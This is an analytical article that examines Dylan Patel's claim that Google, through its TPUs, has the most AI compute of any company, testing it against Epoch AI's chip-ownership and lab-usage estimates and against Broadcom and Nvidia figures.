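# Dylan Patel's claim that Google's TPUs give it the most AI compute

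## What Patel has claimed about Google's compute since 2023

Dylan Patel is an American semiconductor analyst and the founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that estimates who buys the world's AI chips and where they end up. In 2023, Patel argued that Google had more computing power for AI, or "compute", than any other company, and that its lead over OpenAI and others would grow. Most AI developers train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from Nvidia. Google buys GPUs too, but it also designs its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with help from the chip company Broadcom. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the TPU. Patel based his argument on this additional supply.

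Because AI chips differ in speed, analysts measure fleets in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the leading AI GPU of 2023) that would have the same peak arithmetic speed on paper. The Decoder reported an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Google's TPUs had the arithmetic capacity of at least 600,000 H100s. The other common unit is the gigawatt, for the electrical power a fleet draws. Converting gigawatts to computing power requires knowing the chip types. By figures Patel gave in October 2024, a gigawatt supports between 710,000 and 830,000 H100s, or about 500,000 of Nvidia's later GB200s, each two to three times as fast as an H100.

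Who has the most compute can also depend on whether you count what a company owns or what it uses. Owned compute means the chips a company has bought, whoever uses them. Used compute means the chips an AI developer runs for its own research, training and products, whether it owns or rents them. OpenAI rents capacity from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, so it uses far more than it owns. Google owns a very large fleet of chips, but rents part of it to cloud customers and needs another part for search and advertising.

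### Patel and SemiAnalysis

Patel got into chip analysis through internet forums. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2024, he said that he grew up in rural Georgia, fixed a broken Xbox with advice from a forum, posted about chips for years, and had a job simulating hurricanes and wildfires for a financial company. His posts led to consulting work. In late 2021 he published his first paid article, about the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers put on wafers, and gained 40 subscribers overnight. Semafor reported in July 2023 that his firm had five analysts. By October 2024 it had 14 people, including former employees of Microsoft, hedge funds and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines.

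SemiAnalysis is known for its newsletter, but its large customers pay for data. Patel said in 2024 that almost every hyperscaler (the largest data-centre owners, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon) bought the data. SemiAnalysis says one product, the Accelerator Model, includes Google's TPU shipments by quarter. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart et al., 2026) advertises it as covering TPUs, GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips up to 2030, with the end customer for each. In March 2026, in another Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel said roughly 60 percent of the firm's revenue came from industry and 40 percent from hedge funds.

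These customers give SemiAnalysis a strong reason to be accurate, since a hyperscaler can check the figures for its own orders. They also give it a reason to keep its best numbers from the public. Readers of the free newsletter often get Patel's conclusion without the calculations behind it.

Google does not publish its TPU numbers, which leaves a market for SemiAnalysis's estimates. In late 2023, on the Latent Space podcast episode *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, Patel called the total a closely guarded secret, unknown even to most people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. SemiAnalysis therefore works from the supply chain. TSMC makes the silicon, other firms supply memory and licensed parts of the design, and the contract manufacturer Celestica builds the boxes that hold the chips. Someone who collects enough of the orders between these companies can estimate how many TPUs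 will be made. The firm tracks data centres through land purchases, permits and orders for gas turbines.

In the third quarter of 2025, SemiAnalysis saw planned TPU capacity rise several times within six weeks. Patel attributed much of the increase to chips that Google was selling to the AI developer Anthropic. He warned that his account of why Google agreed to the sale was "the narrative I've spun myself" from wafer orders and data-centre contracts, which are better evidence of how many chips were planned than of Google's motives.

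### The 2023 reports

*Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* (Patel, Cozma and Wong, 12 April 2023), the first of the 2023 reports, was about cost rather than how much compute Google has. It argued that chip design accounts for only a fraction of the true cost of AI infrastructure, and that Google's strength lay in how it joins chips into a system. In 2013 Google realised that deploying AI at any scale would take twice as many data centres, and began work on the TPU, which went into production in 2016.

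A large model runs on many chips at once, and the links between them cost money, draw power and fail. Google wired its fourth-generation chip, the TPUv4, into pods of 4,096. Each chip connects directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid that loops back on itself. Nvidia's fast links connected up to 256 GPUs at the time. Google joined blocks of 64 chips with its own optical switches. A full pod used 48 of them, while an Nvidia system of that size needed about 568 conventional switches.

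The saving was smaller than those counts suggest. Patel and colleagues estimated that one of Google's switches cost 12.8 to 14 times as much to manufacture as one of Nvidia's, so 48 of them cost as much as 614 to 672 Nvidia switches, slightly more than the whole Nvidia set. Google's layout cost the same or less only when the comparison included the extra optical transceivers in Nvidia's layout. Google's optical switches could also route around broken machines. Patel and colleagues estimated that without these switches, a training run on 2,000 TPUs would lose half its useful output even if each host machine were available 99.9 percent of the time.

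Patel and colleagues concluded that Google got more performance than Microsoft or Amazon for each dollar of total cost of ownership, which is the full cost of running a chip over its life, including servers, networking, power and buildings. But they called some of Google's chip-level performance claims disingenuous and pointed out that the TPUv4i, which Google had designed for inference (running a trained model to answer users), could not run PaLM, one of Google's best models. A lower cost lets Google install more chips per dollar, but it does not show how many chips Google has.

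Patel made the claim about size on 28 August 2023, in *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023). The article divided AI developers into the "GPU-rich", a handful of firms with more than 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, and the "GPU-poor", who included Hugging Face, Databricks and Together. Its section on Google was headed "The Most Compute Rich Firm In The World". It forecast that by the end of 2023 Google would exceed the compute used to pre-train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, by five times, and that Google's building programme put it on a path to twenty times by the end of 2024. Business Insider's *The tech world is being dividing into 'GPU rich' and 'GPU poor.'* (2023) brought the ranking, with Google at the top, to a wider audience.

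The evidence was a chart of advanced chips added each quarter, which only SemiAnalysis's paying subscribers could see. In the free text, Patel and Nishball said they had counted only new TPUv5s for Google. They left out all the TPUv4s already in place, a lighter version of the TPUv4, the GPUs that Google used internally, and the TPUv5e, a smaller chip that they thought would probably be the main one for running smaller language models. They assumed that OpenAI's total number of GPUs would grow fourfold in two years, which they described as giving the company every benefit of the doubt.

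Every omission lowered Google's total, so the chart looked conservative. The TPUv5e alone was a large omission. On Latent Space, Patel put its production at about a million chips and described it as about half the size of a TPUv5. A few days after the August report, Patel and Kostovic (2023) wrote in *TPUv5e* that the chip would let Google run larger models than OpenAI's at the same cost.

Patel and Nishball counted cautiously, but their comparison was still unfair. They counted chips, even though a TPUv5 and an H100 do different amounts of arithmetic. More seriously, they compared all the TPUv5s Google was adding, for any purpose, with the GPUs available to a single lab. Google could own several times as much compute as OpenAI used and still give its own researchers less.

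A repost on the forum Grapevine, headed *Google will quite literally have more TPUv5's than OpenAI, Meta, CoreWeave, Oracle*, made a stronger claim. It added Amazon to the list and compared Google's TPUv5s with the GPUs of all five companies combined. The repost includes the report's subtitle and link, which ties the claim to SemiAnalysis. But the line does not appear in the report's free text, and Business Insider did not quote it, so the repost is the only source for its exact wording. The list also omits Microsoft, which The Decoder named as Nvidia's largest customer, so beating those five would not by itself have made Google first.

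Patel made the claim most plainly later that year on Latent Space, where he predicted that Google would have "more compute than any other company in the world, period", and by a large factor. In the same conversation, he gave figures for Nvidia's output, 400,000 H100s in one quarter and 530,000 in the next, but no total for Google.

### Altman's reply

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X to the August report the day it appeared. He called it incredible that Google had got "that semianalysis guy" to publish its "internal marketing/recruiting chart", and added "lol", according to Business Insider's *AI bros are at war over declarations that Google's upcoming Gemini AI* (2023). Patel replied with a doctored picture of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, force-feeding Altman milk. According to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google's New AI Crushes GPT-4*,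 Patel wrote that "the data is from a supplier of Google", and SemiAnalysis had drawn the chart itself.

Altman's post suggested that the chart was Google's own publicity, but did not dispute any number. Patel's answer, if accepted, addresses that suggestion reasonably well. It does less to settle the figures, because a supplier knows what Google has ordered from it but may not know when the finished chips will go into use or which part of Google will get them.

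Other critics questioned the inference from more chips to better models. One X user told Business Insider's readers, in effect, that five times the compute does not mean five times the quality. A commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed to the importance of data and the training process, and wanted to see Gemini, Google's forthcoming model, beat GPT-4 at actual tasks. Patel and Nishball had measured only computation, and had left open whether Google would release its models without weakening them. But their title described Gemini as smashing GPT-4 "by 5X", which readers could reasonably take as a claim about quality. Patel did believe that compute and quality went together. On Latent Space, he granted that data matters but held that a larger model will do better on any given data.

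### The Dwarkesh Podcast interviews

Neither of Patel's two long interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel contains the claim that Google has the most compute.

In October 2024 Patel discussed the largest clusters, meaning groups of chips that a developer connects to work on one job. He described clusters of 100,000 H100s at OpenAI and at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He also said Microsoft and its partners were building at least five clusters of 100,000 GB200s for OpenAI, and he mentioned a one-gigawatt Microsoft site in 2026. Google came up mostly for its chip design and as a TSMC customer. This is weak evidence that Patel had changed his mind, because a company can own the largest fleet without having the largest cluster.

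In the March 2026 interview, Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic each had roughly 2 to 2.5 gigawatts, and that by the end of the year Anthropic might reach 5 or 6 and OpenAI a little more. He replied "Buy my data" when the host then asked how many gigawatts Google would have by the end of 2027.

Patel said Google's compute was "almost all TPU", so its researchers could shape their models around one family of chips, while Anthropic had to work across Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainiums. But he also said Google had to install a great many GPUs because it could not get enough TPUs made to fill its data centres. By his account, when Google asked TSMC for more, TSMC offered perhaps 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. Nvidia had committed to its orders much earlier. He said Google's budget of about $180 billion for the year did not indicate how many chips it would have by December, since a large part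 was going to turbine deposits for 2028 and 2029 and buildings for 2027.

In 2023, Patel and Nishball presented Google as the one potential saviour from dependence on Nvidia, but by 2026 Google was behind Nvidia in the queue at TSMC.

### Three claims in one

By then Google was also selling TPUs to other firms, as *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) had described. In August 2026, Kan and colleagues, including Patel, argued that Google was selling its compute to Gemini's fiercest competitors. A company that sells its advantage may still have the most chips, so the 2023 claim has to be split into separate claims before anyone can test it.

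The claim has three parts. The first is that Google has bought more AI compute than any other company, with every fleet measured in the same unit. The second is that Google's own lab has more compute to work with than OpenAI or Anthropic, which is true only if enough of the fleet is left for Gemini after search, advertising and cloud customers have taken their share. The third is that TPUs are cheaper or better than Nvidia's chips, which could be true or false whatever the size of Google's fleet. In April 2023, Patel and colleagues argued that TPUs had a cost advantage at the level of whole systems. The August chart was about Google's purchases, but Patel and Nishball compared Google with OpenAI, which encouraged readers to draw a conclusion about the labs.

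## Whether Google owns the most AI compute

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's holdings at the end of 2025 at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. TPUs supplied almost 4 million of that, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported the split as 3.8 million H100-equivalents from TPUs and 1.3 million from GPUs. Google received more than 5.6 million physical TPUs between late 2022 and early November 2025, according to Epoch's data.

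By the same estimates, Microsoft came second with just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Amazon had about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* put the combined share of Google and these four companies at 71 percent of the world total.

Google's first place depends on its TPUs, so the ranking is only as reliable as the TPU count. With only its GPUs, Google would be well behind Meta and not far ahead of Oracle.

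### Counting TPUs from Broadcom's revenue

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which publicly reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data starts from those reports.

Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, up from $12.2 billion in 2024. Some of this came from networking chips. Broadcom's executives told investors that custom AI chips made up 65 to 70 percent of the total, which gives around $13 billion for 2025.

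Epoch AI then estimated how much of that Google paid. For 2024, it subtracted the $987 million that Meta reported spending with Broadcom and attributed the remaining $7 to 7.5 billion to Google. For 2025, it used three methods. If TPU spending grew at the same rate as Google's capital spending, about 75 percent, it would reach $12 to 13 billion. If Google accounted for 90 percent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue, it would have paid about $12 billion. Other analysts' models ranged from $11 to 13 billion.

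These results are close, but they share some weaknesses. The capital-spending estimate starts from the 2024 figure, which may be slightly too high. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom’s Growth into 2026 and Beyond* (2025) listed ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a probable third Broadcom customer alongside Google and Meta. If ByteDance was already buying in 2024, Epoch's subtraction counted ByteDance's chips as Google's.

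Epoch AI then estimated a price for each generation of TPU by adding up the costs of the silicon, the memory, TSMC's packaging and the board, and applying a profit margin of about 60 percent for Broadcom. At that margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The price of the newest chip, the TPUv7, is the least certain. Epoch's median estimate was $12,000, while one research firm estimated $8,000 and one analyst $13,000. The uncertainty matters little for 2025, because Google received few TPUv7s before the end of that year.

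To convert dollars into a number of chips, Epoch also needed to know how much of each TPU generation Broadcom supplied each quarter. Little public information exists on this, so Epoch relied heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts, who said production switches quickly from one generation to the next.

The last step is converting to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed by an H100's, both measured in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gave the TPUv7's speed as 4,614 trillion operations a second. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so a TPUv7 counts as 2.33 H100s. The ratios below for older chips come from Epoch's chip-level data.

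The production mix makes a large difference to the result. Here is what $12 billion would buy at Epoch's median prices if Google had spent it all on one chip:

| Chip | Price | Chips bought | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.46 | 0.9 million |
| TPUv6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 0.93 | 2.7 million |
| TPUv7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.33 | 2.3 million |

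TPUv6e chips provide almost three times as much computing power per dollar as TPUv5p chips. In Epoch's data, about 80 percent of Google's TPU spending in 2025 went to the TPUv6e, so the estimate is near the top of the possible range.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch revised its estimated mix of TPU generations by assuming faster switches to new ones. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5 percent, but its estimate of their computing power by 36 percent.

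### Counting Microsoft's chips

Microsoft relies mainly on Nvidia, so its total depends on how many chips Nvidia sold and what share Microsoft bought. According to the *Methodology* for its ownership data, Epoch AI takes the shares from financial analysts and the research firm Omdia, then checks them against Nvidia's statements and the buyers' capital spending. It puts Microsoft's share at about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Meta's share rose from 11 percent in 2024 to about 13 percent in 2025, while Google's and Amazon's each rose from about 8 to about 9 percent.

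To match Google, Microsoft would have had to buy about 30 percent of Nvidia's output. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue. If Microsoft accounted for 30 percent, the rest of that group would account for little more than 20 percent. That is inconsistent with Meta's capital spending and with press reports that Google, Amazon and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's newest systems.

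If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch estimates, Google and Microsoft would both own more compute, because both buy from Nvidia. Microsoft would overtake Google only if Nvidia's true sales were more than 70 percent above the estimate.

Nvidia's figures rule that out. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, called Blackwell, by October 2025, excluding those sent to China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Raising its Blackwell estimate to match Huang's figure would add roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents to Microsoft's fleet and 100,000 to Google's.

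### Testing the 2023 comparison

Epoch's figures can also be used to test a claim that circulated in 2023, that Google would have more TPUv5s than the combined GPUs of OpenAI, Meta, CoreWeave, Oracle and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists chips sold by type and quarter but not by buyer, so the rivals' numbers below come from applying Epoch's ownership shares to Nvidia's 2023 sales outside China. Oracle's share is a guess of 5 percent, its approximate share in 2024. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, added about 44,000 H100s by Epoch's count. OpenAI rented its chips, so the last row adds all the GPUs Microsoft bought, which is more than OpenAI can have used from Microsoft.

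| Chips added in 2023 | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google, TPUv5e and TPUv5p | 810,000 | 165,000 |
| Meta, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave | about 300,000 | about 270,000 |
| The same four plus all of Microsoft | about 530,000 | about 470,000 |

Patel's claim was right about the number of chips but wrong by a wide margin about computing power. Google added more TPUv5s than all five rivals combined added GPUs, even if Microsoft's entire purchase is counted as OpenAI's. But nearly all of Google's chips were TPUv5e, which have a fifth of the computing power of an H100. Google's new TPUv5s therefore had only about 60 percent of the computing power added by four of those rivals, Meta, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave.

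The claim is even weaker on the terms Patel and Nishball set in August 2023, because they said their chart left out the TPUv5e. Without that chip, Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 15,000 TPUv5s in 2023 and 520,000 in 2024. Meta, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave added nearly 900,000 GPUs in 2024, so Google would have added fewer chips as well as less computing power. SemiAnalysis may have been working from a different production schedule, and Epoch's split between the two kinds of TPUv5 is uncertain, but the claim is false in computing power on any reading of Epoch's data.

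The evidence better supports Patel's broader claim, that Google had the most compute of any company. By the same rough method, Google had about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and Microsoft had about 250,000. The gap is small enough that an error in Microsoft's share could reverse the order, although Epoch's data also understates Google's total by leaving out TPUs from before late 2022. Patel was probably right that Google was first, but wrong that it was ahead by a large factor.

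### The counts made in 2024

Epoch AI first put Google at the top in October 2024, when its researchers wrote that Google "probably has the most AI compute capacity of any single company", as quoted by The Decoder. The method was cruder than the later one. Epoch estimated that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of about 3 million H100s between early 2022 and mid-2024, and divided them among customers by each customer's share of Nvidia's revenue.

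For TPUs, Epoch AI used reports from two semiconductor research firms, TechInsights and SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis had reported that Google was running millions of TPUs in data centres that drew more than a gigawatt. Epoch AI calculated that this was equivalent to about 650,000 H100s, assuming that the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPUv4.

Another public estimate from late 2024 also put Google first, with 1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, compared with 750,000 to 900,000 for Microsoft. It assumed that Google spent twice as much on TPUs as on GPUs and quoted SemiAnalysis's 2023 description of Google as the most compute-rich firm in the world.

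These counts give Patel little independent support, since both drew on his firm's work. Epoch's later model is better evidence because it starts from Broadcom's revenue instead. It gives about 650,000 H100-equivalents of TPUs by the end of September 2024, almost exactly what Epoch had worked out from SemiAnalysis's power figure. The match is partly luck, because the later count leaves out TPUs made before late 2022, but the two methods still gave similar answers.

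### What could remove Google's lead

With 1.3 million H100-equivalents of GPUs, Google has more compute than Microsoft as long as its TPUs add more than about 2.2 million. Epoch's central estimate for the TPUs is 3.8 million, and the bottom of its confidence interval is 3.1 million. Reversing the whole January 2026 revision would still leave about 2.8 million. Google would be roughly level with Microsoft if all the money Epoch assigns to the TPUv6e in 2025 had bought TPUv5p chips instead, but Google had no obvious reason to keep buying mostly the older chip.

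Epoch AI counts a TPU when Broadcom delivers it, but installation can take weeks or months, so some of the chips it counts may not be running yet. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were in operation if installation took three months.

This delay affects Microsoft as well as Google. Even if Google had switched on none of the chips it received in the last quarter of 2025, and Microsoft had switched on all of its chips, Google would still have had about 3.8 million H100-equivalents running, against Microsoft's 3.5 million. Google would need to be about two quarters behind Microsoft in switching on chips to lose its lead. That seems unlikely, because Patel said in March 2026 that Google could not get enough TPUs to fill its data centres.

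Broadcom is less sure about its customers in general. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, wondered whether they would deploy its chips "on a timely basis" (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

The unit of measurement is a bigger problem, because a chip's memory, links to other chips or software can keep it from reaching its rated speed. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. When a model is answering users, how fast a chip can read its memory often matters more.

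Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6.

This could hurt Google in particular. The TPUv6e supplied nearly 90 percent of the TPU computing power Google added in 2025. It counts for twice as much as a TPUv5p in H100-equivalents, although it has much less memory. Google would fall behind Microsoft if its TPUs did less than about 58 percent of the work their rated speed implies, relative to Nvidia's chips. A shortfall that large is implausible for training but possible for inference with very large models, so Google's lead in that kind of inference is less certain.

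The remaining weakness is that Epoch AI, by its own account, relies significantly on public research by other analysts, including Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis. The figures for Broadcom's revenue do not come from SemiAnalysis, but the production mix comes from unnamed experts, some of whom may share sources with SemiAnalysis. Epoch also quotes an unnamed industry analyst as evidence that Google still bought many GPUs, and the analyst's words match Patel's remark about Google's data centres.

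Such estimates can be far off. Epoch first estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, then cut the figure after Amazon disclosed that it had about 1.4 million. An error of that size in the TPU count would bring Google's TPUs down to 2.1 million H100-equivalents, just enough to put Microsoft first. Such an error is less likely for TPUs, because Epoch has Broadcom's accounts to work from, whereas it inferred the Trainium2 number mostly from two data-centre sites.

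### TPUs in 2026

Epoch's ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, and its data for the first quarter of 2026 was not yet final when it calculated the five hyperscalers' combined share. It has newer figures for TPU production. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. They had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments and more than half that of all the TPUs Google had received by the end of 2025.

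Google does not own all of these chips. Until the end of 2025, it rented TPUs to other companies but still owned them, so Epoch AI could count every TPU as Google's. Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s directly from Broadcom, and Epoch expected Anthropic to take 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in October that OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs and that Oracle would rent them out.

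If Anthropic took 20 percent of the third quarter's shipments and Google the rest, Google added about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in three months, nearly half of Microsoft's whole fleet at the end of 2025. But Microsoft and everyone else have been buying chips too. Measured in computing power, TPU shipments were about two and a half times as large as a year earlier, and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that total AI chip sales had been growing at about the same rate. TPU shipments are therefore growing about as fast as the market, but Google is keeping a smaller part of them, so its share of the world's compute may have stopped rising unless it has also bought many more GPUs.

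## Whether Google's own AI lab has more compute than OpenAI

Google has computing power equivalent to about 5 million H100s, almost three times what OpenAI rents. But OpenAI can use nearly everything it rents, while Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, gets only part of Google's total. Whether DeepMind has more compute than OpenAI depends on how large that part is.

Google does not publish DeepMind's share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimated the used compute of five American labs at the end of 2025:

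| Lab | Used compute, H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's median is 10 percent above DeepMind's, a small gap given how wide the intervals are. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, DeepMind had roughly a 40 percent chance of being ahead. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, but it could have been ahead of DeepMind.

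### How much of Google's fleet goes to DeepMind

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates DeepMind's compute starting from the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned. Epoch assumes a chip goes into use between half a quarter and two quarters after its sale. On that basis, 69 percent of the fleet, or 3.42 million H100-equivalents, was running at the end of the year. About half of this served Google Cloud and half served the rest of the company. DeepMind's models use part of each half, because Google Cloud sells businesses access to Gemini as well as renting out chips.

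| Part of Google | Running compute | DeepMind's share | DeepMind's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 1.71 million | 35% | 0.60 million |
| Everything else | 1.71 million | 57% | 0.97 million |
| Total | 3.42 million | 46% | 1.57 million |

Epoch's published median is 1.58 million, slightly different because it comes from many random draws of each input.

The 35 and 57 percent figures are guesses that Epoch narrowed with indirect evidence, and its interval for the combined share runs from 32 to 67 percent. With one-third of the running chips, DeepMind would have had 1.14 million H100-equivalents and ranked third, just behind Anthropic. With two-thirds, it would have had 2.28 million, about 30 percent more than OpenAI. It would have matched OpenAI with a share of 51 percent.

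A modest change in how quickly Google installs its chips is also enough to reverse the order of the two labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published in May 2026, assumed a delay of one quarter and put Google's running fleet at around 4 million H100-equivalents. At a 46 percent share, DeepMind would then have had 1.84 million, more than OpenAI.

### The evidence for DeepMind's share

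The half-and-half split is the most reliable of these numbers because it comes from the company. Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said Google had expected to give Cloud around half of its computing capacity in 2025. In February 2026, Alphabet forecast "just over half" for the coming year. Epoch AI could not tell whether Alphabet was dividing computing power, electricity or money.

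For the Cloud half, Epoch reasoned from Gemini's place in the market. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranked Google third in AI for businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100-equivalents to serve all its users, so Gemini's business customers are unlikely to have needed more than that.

SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, has estimated that training at DeepMind takes roughly 40 percent of all Google's compute. That would mean DeepMind had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for training alone, and adding the compute for business use of Gemini would take it past OpenAI. The estimate supports Patel's 2023 claim better than Epoch's does, but it is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's split. Training belongs to the half outside Cloud, so only 10 percent of Google's compute would be left for the Gemini app, the AI answers in search, advertising, translation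 and everything else in that half, which is implausibly little.

Alphabet spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", a heading that covers its shared AI research along with philanthropy and some legal and personnel costs. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, including about $8 billion on compute, and used around 900,000 H100-equivalents for that work. DeepMind's compute costs less because the lab mainly uses TPUs and does not have to cover an outside cloud provider's profit. Epoch took this as weak evidence that DeepMind had on the order of 1 million H100-equivalents for research and training.

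That doesn't fit well with Epoch's central estimate, which leaves DeepMind only 0.97 million for research and consumer products combined. If the spending evidence is right, 1.58 million is too low. DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI for research, even if it had less in total. But nobody outside Alphabet knows how much of the $16.76 billion went to salaries and data, so the accounts are not precise enough to settle a gap of 10 percent.

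### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's total is more certain because the company disclosed its capacity in gigawatts: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumed that the computing time OpenAI bought came from the same mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s. With roughly three H100-generation chips for every two of the newer Blackwells, a megawatt supports about 945 H100-equivalents, so 1.9 gigawatts supports 1.8 million. Epoch's full model, which also includes older chips and allows for errors in the power figure, gives 1.74 million.

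The main uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch thinks it 90 percent likely that OpenAI was counting only computing equipment. If the figure also included cooling and other building needs, OpenAI could have had little more than 1 million H100-equivalents, and DeepMind would probably have been ahead. But that low a total is unlikely, because OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the rental prices of the time.

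The disclosed figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the total by as much as 25 percent, to nearly 2.2 million. The estimate for DeepMind includes Gemini's use through Google Cloud, so the comparison slightly favors Google. However, OpenAI cannot move Microsoft's chips to its own research.

Anthropic's figure of 1.19 million is less certain. It relies on an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI, a competitor, gave its investors. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet. However, Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses cheaper chips. About half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2, which does less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwells.

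OpenAI's disclosures also make it possible to check the comparison that Patel and Nishball made in 2023. At the end of that year, OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents, and Google owned roughly 300,000. If 70 percent of Google's chips were running, DeepMind needed half of those running chips to match OpenAI. Google's larger purchases therefore did not establish, even in 2023, that its researchers had more compute. For the end of 2024, Epoch's median estimates are 420,000 for DeepMind and 384,000 for OpenAI, but Epoch calls its assumption about DeepMind's share that year "a fairly unprincipled guess".

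### Why Google sold TPUs to Anthropic

In March 2026 Patel described how Google came to sell about a million TPUv7s to Anthropic, an account he had pieced together from supply-chain data. He said the two main people on Anthropic's compute team had come from Google and secured the chips before Google saw how fast demand was growing. Google had to explain to TSMC why it suddenly wanted so many. Then Gemini 3 and the image generator Nano Banana brought Google a surge of users, and management wanted more chips for Google's own use. Patel said people at DeepMind thought the sale was insane.

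Patel's account explains the first sale better than the later ones. He says Google "woke up" towards the end of 2025, but Epoch AI noted that Anthropic signed another deal with Google, for several gigawatts, in April 2026. Google must have known what the chips were worth when it made that sale.

Google Cloud's explanation is that selling compute is its business. When asked why he sold to a company that competes with Gemini, its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said this was the natural consequence of Google being a "platform company", according to Kan and colleagues. On Alphabet's earnings call in October 2026, Kurian said that Google Cloud had more than 100 significant TPU customers. He added that placing TPUs in customers' and other providers' data centres would open a wider market, Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*.

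Kan and colleagues estimated that Gemini was bringing in $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. They expected Google Cloud to be earning more than $73 billion a year from other companies' AI work by the end of 2027, plus $120 billion from TPU sales.

They also estimated that more than 20 percent of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic. If DeepMind got 46 percent of the rest, it would receive about 37 percent of new TPUs, less than twice as many as Anthropic buys outright. Anthropic also rents hundreds of thousands of TPUs from Google Cloud. Kan and colleagues said that Anthropic and Meta had committed to rent many hundreds of thousands more over the following six quarters.

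Meta's rental began with a reported six-year, $10 billion deal. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for Meta's contracts, that would pay for about 140,000 H100-equivalents, so the later commitments must be much larger.

Kan and colleagues objected most to the length of the contracts. Meta and SpaceX also sell spare capacity, but on terms that let them take it back for their own researchers, whereas Google could not return these TPUs to DeepMind. They estimated Google's backlog of TPU system sales at over $150 billion and the price at around $35 billion a gigawatt. That is more than 4 gigawatts, compared with the 3.3 gigawatts that OpenAI and Anthropic together had at the end of 2025.

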